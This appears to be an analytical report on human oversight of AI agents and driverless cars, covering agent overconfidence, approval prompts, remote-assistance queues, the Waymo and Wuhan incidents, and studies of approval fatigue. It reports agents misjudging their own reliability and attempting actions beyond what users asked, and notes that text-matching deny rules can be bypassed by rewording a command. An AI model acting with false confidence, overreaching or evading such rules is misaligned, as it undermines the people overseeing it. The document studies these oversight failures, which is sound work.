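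*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour et al., 2026) reported that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates were best calibrated when the agent was asked to look for bugs in the work instead of whether it was correct. Newer models may do better than those tested. But if an agent checks its work with the same knowledge it used to do the work, a misunderstanding can affect both the work and the check.

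In that example, the agents put their chance of failure at 23% when it was 78%, about 3.4 times as high. The study measured whole tasks, but if an agent underestimated the risk of a single command by the same factor, it would rate a 0.3% chance of being wrong at about 0.09%. That is just under the 0.1% threshold, so the agent would go ahead without asking.

Such errors are also hard to detect by testing. Suppose an agent rates 1,000 commands at a 0.1% chance of error each. If the estimate is right, there is a 37% chance that none will be wrong. If the real chance is 0.3%, there is a 5% chance that none will be wrong, which would make the agent look better than it is. Someone would have to check several thousand commands to tell the two error rates apart reliably.

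Designers therefore have a reason to require approval for some types of action, however confident the agent is. An agent that must always ask before sending money will ask even when it is wrongly confident that the payment is right.

### How often agents ask

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, which is appropriate if it is more likely to make mistakes on complex tasks.

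The agent stopped most often to let the user choose between possible approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. The asking rule fits those approvals best, because in most other cases the agent lacked something only the user could supply, such as a preference or a password.

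In 32% of interruptions, users corrected the agent or supplied technical context it lacked, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A correction suggests that the agent might have done better to ask, although the user may have had a preference that no agent could have guessed.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in, which can work as long as they are watching when something goes wrong.

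Anthropic cautioned that the agent might not be stopping at the right moments. Some of its questions may be unnecessary, and features such as a mode for planning before acting may affect how often it asks. To measure how often the agent failed to ask when it should have, researchers would need to examine the actions it took without asking and judge which were mistakes. A high rate of questions isn't enough evidence, because an agent can ask about many trivial choices and still delete the wrong folder without asking.

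### What happens when a car asks

A driverless car usually sends a request when its software finds a scene ambiguous. Aurora's example is an unusual road closure, and Motional's is unfamiliar traffic controls at a pickup and drop-off point. Waymo's cars also ask when they could confidently continue but might benefit from more context. Many of Waymo's requests are simpler, such as asking someone to check whether the car is empty or clean.

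Waymo's system then matches the request with an available staff member who is qualified to handle that type of request. Motional's car typically stops or slows to a very low speed before sending a description of the situation and a plan. Motional's staff can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see or hear inside the cabin. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car detects and see what it plans to do, which helps them notice when it has misread the scene.

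What staff can send back varies between companies:

| Company | What remote staff can send |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers to the car's questions, or a suggested path around an obstacle |
| Motional | Approval of the car's plan, a different path, or a direction to move or stop |
| May Mobility | Approval of a choice the car proposes outside its normal driving behaviour, or a suggestion of their own |
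| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, or a suggested path |
| Tesla | Advice, a changed path or destination, a short nudge forwards or backwards, door locking or a system restart |

If a Motional car plans to wait for a blocked pickup area to clear, an employee might suggest two lane changes to get around it instead. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data. May Mobility's cars can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Aurora's trucks follow advice only if they can find a safe way to do so. These checks are better at catching an unsafe path than a wrong answer about the rules of the road.

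Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before a person answers, which is consistent with the asking rule. A car that keeps driving while it waits loses almost no time by asking, so it can ask even when it is only slightly unsure and ignore the answer if the scene becomes clear. Waymo also reported that requests per mile have fallen over time. It withheld the number of requests and the share that change a car's plan as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the fall comes from better driving or from a higher threshold for asking.

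A car may also resolve its own question wrongly. It might send a request about some cones, then decide before anyone replies that the lane is open. The request is then resolved even if the lane is closed.

Companies use the answers to improve their software, which reduces some kinds of request. According to Motional, help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now makes up about 6%. The company expects to use path plans reviewed by humans as training data, which would further reduce the need for help. But these data come only from scenes in which the car requested help. When a car is confident but wrong, it sends no request, so the software can't learn from the mistake unless someone finds it another way.

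### The cars that drove into freeway closures

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Two incidents led to the order. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280, where highway patrol officers were holding back traffic while debris was cleared. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol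 cars and hesitated. Officers drove into the gap, and the car went back to waiting in line.

It isn't publicly known whether any of the four cars asked for help. Neither the DMV's explanation of the ban nor Waymo's public response mentions it. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the traffic break, so it couldn't have known what messages the car and the company's staff exchanged. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no vehicles collided. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

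Waymo gave more detail about 13 similar events earlier in the year in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo concluded that these seven had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo didn't state in the report whether any of the 13 cars had asked for help.

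Elliot Slade, a Waymo passenger, told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026) that his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it. SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over before the car reached the construction zone. That conflicts with Waymo's statement that its staff never drive cars remotely. The car may instead have been getting remote advice, which a passenger could easily mistake for a takeover. If so, it had asked for help and entered the zone anyway, but the video alone can't establish this.

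The causes Waymo gave would defeat the asking rule in different ways. A car that doesn't recognise a closure estimates its chance of error as near zero, so it doesn't ask for help. Lowering the threshold would help only if that estimate were higher. If the car rates a closed lane as 99.99% likely to be open, it will ask only at a threshold below 0.01%, where it would also ask about a great many lanes that are open.

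A car that recognises the closure but swerves into it to avoid something else may detect the risk but has no time to ask for help. At 65 miles per hour it covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so an answer that takes that long would often arrive after the car had passed the cones. Waymo's update makes cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which gives both the software and the staff longer to respond. The company also made remote staff better able to help a car that has already entered a construction zone. This suggests that their tools for that situation had been limited, so a request might not have achieved much.

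On Interstate 280, the traffic ahead had stopped, and the car had plenty of time to wait safely behind the patrol cars while someone looked at the scene. Asking for help would have done little harm, but driving into a lane that officers were clearing could have killed someone. If the car didn't ask, its software either underestimated the chance that passing was wrong or had no rule that made it wait.

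Waymo's record shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to when a car should ask for help. In May the company said its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have passed through about 380,000 zones between 11 April and 18 May. There were 13 reported entries into closed freeway zones in that period, or about one for every 29,000 zones. The comparison is rough, because most of the 380,000 were probably on ordinary streets. But the rule for asking depends on the chance of error in the scene in front of the car. On 18 May that chance was evidently far higher on one part of the network, since seven cars made the same kind of mistake within a day.

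Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so one car's mistake can alert the company to a problem with the others. If a passenger or a police officer reports the first car to enter a closed road, the company can keep the rest of the fleet off that road, even if none of the other cars would have asked for help.

Other safeguards work even when the car's software does not register uncertainty. Scott Moura, of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that transportation agencies already send data about highway construction to exchanges that connect to vehicles. A car that receives notice of a planned closure this way can avoid it or ask for help even if its cameras detect nothing unusual. Waymo made changes in June to better identify planned construction zones, but cars still entered the closure near Burlingame five months later.

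The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo logs every interaction between a car and its remote staff, so it could also tell the DMV whether each car asked for help before going in and, if so, when it asked and what answer it received.

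## How many machines one person can supervise

A person supervising several machines can usually solve only one problem at a time, so if two machines need help at once, one has to wait. How many machines a person can supervise depends on how long each can work without help and how long helping one takes. It also depends on whether they tend to need help at the same time, as many Waymo cars did when San Francisco lost power in December 2025.

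### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that crosses a field of trees and rocks. The user points it in a direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time, or NT, is how long the user can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, or IT, is how long the user needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working:

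fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up a tenth of the user's time, so the fan-out is (9 + 1)/1 = 10. If an AI agent works for 20 minutes and its user then spends five minutes checking the result and giving new instructions, the fan-out is 5.

A robot that could find its own way around a tree would have a longer neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that methods developed for slow radio links, such as giving a robot waypoints, also help a busy user.

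A longer neglect time isn't always better. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but it also gets less done. A robot that accepted instructions written in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than they saved.

The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, although it tends to rise as the user takes on more robots and has to remember what each was doing. Interaction time is also hard to measure, because an observer can't tell whether a silent user is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, then calculate the interaction effort from those figures.

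### Machines that wait unnoticed

The basic formula assumes that the user helps each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same result as before. But if the robot that works for nine minutes has to wait two minutes for its one minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

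A machine that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed. To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones each. In two half-hour sessions, the operators had to revise the drones' plans as threats and targets changed. Each group of three used a different version of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to one that fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it.

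On average, the drones waited 35 seconds in the queue but 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle in the busier session by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others.

One version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested how to spread out the work. In the busier session, operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that already needed attention.

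These percentages are rough because each version had only three participants. But the experiment suggests that it helps if machines alert the supervisor when they need attention, as Waymo's cars and AI agents at approval gates do, so that the supervisor doesn't have to notice that one has stopped. A machine can do this only for problems it detects.

### The 70% guideline

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time taken up by requests. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once utilisation passed about 70%. In one of these studies, 42 US Navy personnel managed 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them to new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft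 instead of 10 or 11.

These results come from military simulations and air traffic control, so 70% is only a rule of thumb for someone advising driverless cars. At very low utilisation, an operator may get bored and stop paying attention.

### Why queues grow suddenly

Even an operator whose performance never declined would need spare time, because requests arrive irregularly. For a team, utilisation is:

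ρ = λ / (cμ)

λ is the number of requests that arrive per minute, c is the number of operators, and μ is the number of requests each operator can answer per minute. If ρ is above 1, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, and the queue grows until demand falls or more staff arrive.

Long waits can begin well before that point, because a team can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity. Suppose one operator can answer two requests a minute and ten are waiting. At 50% utilisation, one new request arrives each minute, so the queue shrinks by one a minute and clears in ten minutes. At 90%, new requests arrive at 1.8 a minute, so the queue shrinks by only 0.2 a minute and takes 50 minutes to clear, and another burst of requests may well arrive before then.

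If requests arrive independently and answers take a randomly varying time, the average wait for a single operator is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average answer time. With an average answer time of 30 seconds:

| Utilisation | Average wait | Time to clear ten waiting requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
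| 99% | 49.5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Waits are much shorter in a large team with a shared queue, because someone is usually about to become free. With 70 operators, the average wait is about a second at 90% utilisation and about 40 seconds at 99%. Even so, the operators would be busy nearly all the time, so the 70% guideline would still be a reason to hire more.

These short waits also depend on requests being independent. A confusing road closure in Phoenix doesn't make a car in Los Angeles more likely to request help, so on an ordinary day the requests partly even out. But a power cut can make hundreds of cars send the same request within minutes, and then even a large team can fall behind.

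### An example with Waymo's figures

This example uses Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 70 staff on duty and 3,000 cars. It assumes that each request takes 30 seconds of staff time, every car is on the road, any employee can answer any request, and cars never withdraw a request.

Each employee can then answer two requests a minute, so the team can answer 140, or one per car every 21 minutes. At 70% utilisation, the team could accept only 98 a minute, or one per car every 31 minutes.

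Suppose an event raises demand to 200 requests a minute, which is what a thousand cars would produce if each asked once every five minutes. The queue grows by 60 a minute, so after half an hour 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new request waits about 13 minutes for an answer. If demand then falls back to 98 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 42 a minute and takes another 43 minutes to clear.

Demand exceeded capacity by only 43% in this example. The real queue might be shorter, because Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before a person responds. But a stopped car can also block others, which may then send their own requests and lengthen the queue.

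### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited a long time for answers and added to the congestion.

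Fortune describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of a junction, so other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended service that evening, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, summarised the consequences after a city hearing on 2 March 2026. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stopped cars obstructed fire crews on two calls, one of them to the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them.

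SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. That seems too high, since Fortune says the company operated hundreds of cars in the city, and its total fleet was just over 2,500 across five metropolitan areas. The figure may be the number of stops rather than the number of separate cars.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and explained that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, who have the most urgent need to move a car. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case.

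Waymo hasn't published the number of requests. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed one 30-second answer, 70 staff could have answered them all in 50 minutes. They could easily have managed that many over several hours, so the timing of the requests probably mattered more than the total. Answers may also have taken longer than usual because the streets were gridlocked, or fewer staff may have been on duty that day than in February.

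Asking for confirmation made sense when someone could answer within seconds. A car that waits 13 minutes for an answer may block a lane the whole time, and the delay can do more harm than the mistake that confirmation was meant to prevent. When the queue is long, a car should request confirmation less often, provided it can cross safely without help. Waymo's checks apparently did not account for the length of the queue.

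The company has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also now deals with the most urgent problems first and has given its hotline staff more training. Fewer questions from the cars will shorten queues, but people will also check fewer junctions where a police officer may be directing traffic, so the car will have to recognise the officer's signals by itself.

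### Who was to blame

Philip Koopman, who had earlier analysed the Cruise crash, told reporters that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo's account supports much of this, since the cars could cross dark junctions and did so thousands of times. But Waymo had also designed the cars to ask for confirmation, so the software contributed to the overload.

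In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman calls the blackout "a shot across the bow", because the same failure during an earthquake would be far more serious. In the same article, Missy Cummings, who led the 2008 drone experiment and later advised the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. Both argue that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

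Their argument for further permits is sound, because a small fleet's record during a local power cut is weak evidence of how a large fleet would perform. A staff of 70 can immediately answer 20 cars that ask for help at once, but if 2,000 ask, the last waits about 14 minutes, even if each car drives just as well as before.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another. If the first car in the queue can't move until the fifth does, answering requests in order wastes time. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, a weakness across the industry, may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

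### The Wuhan stall

Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go also stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries.

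Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an expressway. He called customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before getting through, and staff then told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, who saw a message on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the car's emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, and got out.

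凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the Wuhan breakdown to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud system, which triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. According to FintecDaily, Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September.

If the link did fail, the stall had a different cause from San Francisco's backlog, and more remote assistants wouldn't have helped because their answers couldn't have reached the cars. Apollo Go needed more people to answer passengers' calls and to go out and move the cars. A company can easily overlook those jobs if it plans only for how many requests for help its cars will send.

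Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had resumed them by late July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. In August, Apollo Go's cars reappeared in some outer districts of Wuhan. A draft national safety standard completed in June requires a car to control itself properly when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4* reports that China has since issued a mandatory standard for highly automated vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

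### Required staffing ratios

Some regulators limit how many machines one person may supervise. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis. ASSURE (2021), an American research alliance, describes a stricter US drone rule that at the time prohibited one person from operating several aircraft at once in commercial and public safety work.

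Companies want each person to supervise many more vehicles, because each remote employee adds to the cost of a ride. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that it was on track for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. This is ten times the number the ministry's guidelines allow, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the guidelines describe officers who can take control of a car in an emergency and Pony AI was describing assistants.

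Staffing ratios matter most when every car needs help at once. With three cars per person and 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits one minute for its turn. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per person, it waits 21 minutes. A strict ratio therefore protects well against a sudden surge, but most of the staff may have little to do on an ordinary day.

A fixed ratio also ignores how often the cars need help and how hard the problems are. One person might be able to supervise 40 cars that each need simple help once a day, but be overwhelmed by five that need help every two minutes. A regulator could instead set a maximum response time and require companies to show that they can meet it when, say, a third of their cars need help within the same ten minutes. This would test how quickly someone responds when a stopped car is blocking an ambulance, however many staff the company employs. The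 United States has no federal standard for either the ratio or the response time.

### What the companies won't disclose

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo cited business confidentiality. In its report, Markey's office gives no reasons for the other refusals.

Outsiders can't calculate the staff's utilisation without knowing how often the cars ask for help. Under the same assumptions as before, if each of Waymo's 3,000 cars asked for help every two hours, the staff would receive 25 requests a minute and be busy 18% of the time. If each car asked every 25 minutes, they would receive 120 requests a minute and be busy 86% of the time. The company would have far less spare capacity in the second case, even though the ratio of cars to staff is the same.

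At the San Francisco hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although the company had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. They also would not say how long the company's disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

Markey's office argues that request rates would reveal how autonomous the cars are. But these rates alone could mislead, since a car that drives recklessly may never request help. Regulators could judge both the car and the staffing if they also received answer times, waiting times and the share of answers that changed what a car did. A company worried about competitors could give them this information in confidence.

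### How to avoid an overload

When many machines request help with the same problem, one answer may be enough for all of them. If 120 of the 200 requests a minute in the earlier example concern dark traffic lights, a single message about the power cut could reduce demand to 80 a minute, well within the team's capacity. Similarly, if ten AI agents stop because the same test server is down, their user can tell all ten to wait. But a wrong answer affects every machine that receives it, so the message should supply a fact, such as "the signals are out in this district", and leave each car to check whether its own junction is clear.

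Priority rules help when some requests are more urgent than others. If 5% of the 1,800 waiting requests are urgent, 90 cars need help first, and 70 staff can answer them in about 40 seconds. The other cars wait slightly longer. The company has to know which requests are urgent, and the system has to keep reassessing the queue, because a car that stops on an empty street may be blocking a fire engine ten minutes later. A user with several AI agents might first answer the one that is holding up other people's work.

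Reserve staff add capacity, but to answer 200 requests a minute at 70% utilisation, Waymo would need about 143 people on duty, 73 more than it had. Few companies would pay that many extra people to wait for a blackout, but they could train employees in other jobs to help when needed. The backlog also depends heavily on how soon the reserves start. If 50 extra people start after 15 minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and the enlarged team can clear them in about 23 minutes. If they start after half an hour, the backlog and the time needed to clear it both double.

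The company can also reduce the number of cars that might ask for help. In the example of 1,000 cars that each ask every five minutes, withdrawing 510 would cut requests from 200 a minute to 98. But the cars can't all leave the road at once, because they have to finish their trips or find somewhere safe to stop, and may need help doing so. If trips last 20 minutes and the company stops accepting passengers only after half an hour, some cars will still be on the road 50 minutes into the emergency.

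A company therefore has to begin reducing its fleet while the queue is still short. It could automatically stop accepting new trips in any district where the expected wait for an answer exceeds one minute. In the example, this happens less than three minutes after the surge begins. Some pauses would prove unnecessary and lose the company fares, but it could resume service within minutes. A user running AI agents can apply the same rule, and lose less by it, by starting no new agents while several are waiting for an answer.

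## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

A company with enough staff to answer every question within seconds can still get wrong answers. People who approve a machine's proposals often miss dangerous ones, and they may miss more as the number of proposals grows. The best measurements come from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day.

### A coding agent's approval gate

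When a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the agent might edit a file and then write a command to run the project's tests. Before the command runs, the software around the AI model compares it with the user's saved rules. It checks the rules that forbid commands first, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow commands without approval, and follows the first match. Many commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, run without approval.

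If no rule determines whether an action is allowed, the agent pauses and prompts the user. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four choices. The user can approve the command once, approve it along with similar commands in future, approve it and switch to the automated reviewer, or refuse. If the user types a reason for refusing, the agent receives it and continues working. If the user refuses without giving a reason, the agent usually stops.

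When a user allows similar commands, the software saves a rule that normally applies to every later session in the same project. Users can also write rules themselves, and a small difference in wording can greatly change what a rule permits. A rule that allows any command beginning with "git log" lets the agent read the history of a program's code, but one that allows any command beginning with "git" also lets it delete branches and overwrite the shared copy. Rules that forbid commands can be too narrow because they match the text of a command, not its effect. If a user forbids commands that begin with "git push", the agent could still send code to a server by writing the same command slightly differently.

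Even a user who reads the whole prompt may not learn what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports of file problems in the study. In 80 of the reports, actions had gone through automatically, in some cases because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session.

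### How often users say yes

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 3% of single actions but 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

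The approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects only to danger will approve 99.9% of them. The gap between approval rates for commands and plans is better evidence, but differences in preference could also explain it. A user may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design, whereas few people care much how an agent runs a test.

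The standing permissions are harder to explain away. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, just as a shell command can, so the second kind of rule is broader than it sounds. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

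People who skip these checks may be careful in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code later can't make up for this, because a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

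In one survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and respondents may have described their own habits too favorably.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. If so, a tool that offers to stop asking after a hundred approvals may give the agent more autonomy than users want it to have.

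### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

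The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two objected, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
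| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943 instead of the reviewer's 937. The testers therefore did worst on the commands where a second opinion was most needed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If routine prompts cause this decline, each one makes the user less likely to catch a dangerous command later. The simple asking rule leaves out this effect.

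Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and published these results in the article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default. The testers were paid to complete a session and had little reason to care about the files, so an engineer working on their own company's database might read more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and a real mistake by an agent is often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command.

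Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than following the same people as they got tired. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the group that had already seen 50. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this study. That matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 planted commands.

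For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well a careful engineer would do on their own project. But the study's limits can't easily explain 910 approvals of clearly dangerous commands. Even if engineers did four times as well as the testers, they would still miss almost half of the dangerous commands.

### When people catch more

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information,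 deleting things and reading private information.

The group with standing rules stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, the group that judged every action stopped roughly 60%, and the automated reviewer stopped roughly 54%. So people who answered prompts did at least about as well as the reviewer, whereas in Anthropic's study they did far worse.

Several differences could account for this. Yan's participants had judged examples of each kind of action beforehand, and they answered 18 prompts rather than 50 or more. The prompts described actions by their everyday consequences. Over a third of the actions were excessive, which frequently reminded participants that refusing was sometimes right, whereas a developer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command.

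Yan's results for standing rules are less encouraging. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was at work. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but 148 excessive actions still went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Setting the rules also took time, so participants didn't reliably save time overall.

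### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistants for driverless cars can give wrong answers even though the car has already narrowed down the questions. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

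The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the car followed, but there was no crash.

The car had done what designers hope for: it stopped in time, flagged what it couldn't determine and sent a question that someone could answer by looking. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB is still investigating the cause, so it isn't known whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the scene or answered too quickly. Other drivers were passing the bus, which may also have led the assistant to think its signals were off.

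Waymo could have limited the harm from such a mistake by checking a "No" more carefully than a "Yes", since a mistaken "No" could have led the car to hit a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute. The company could have required a second person to confirm a "No", or had the car keep waiting while its cameras still showed something like an extended stop arm.

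Waymo already knew about this problem. A month earlier, it had recalled the software in 3,067 cars after some of them passed stopped school buses. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't fully solve the problem and that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. Because the software was still unreliable around school buses, the answers of remote staff mattered more.

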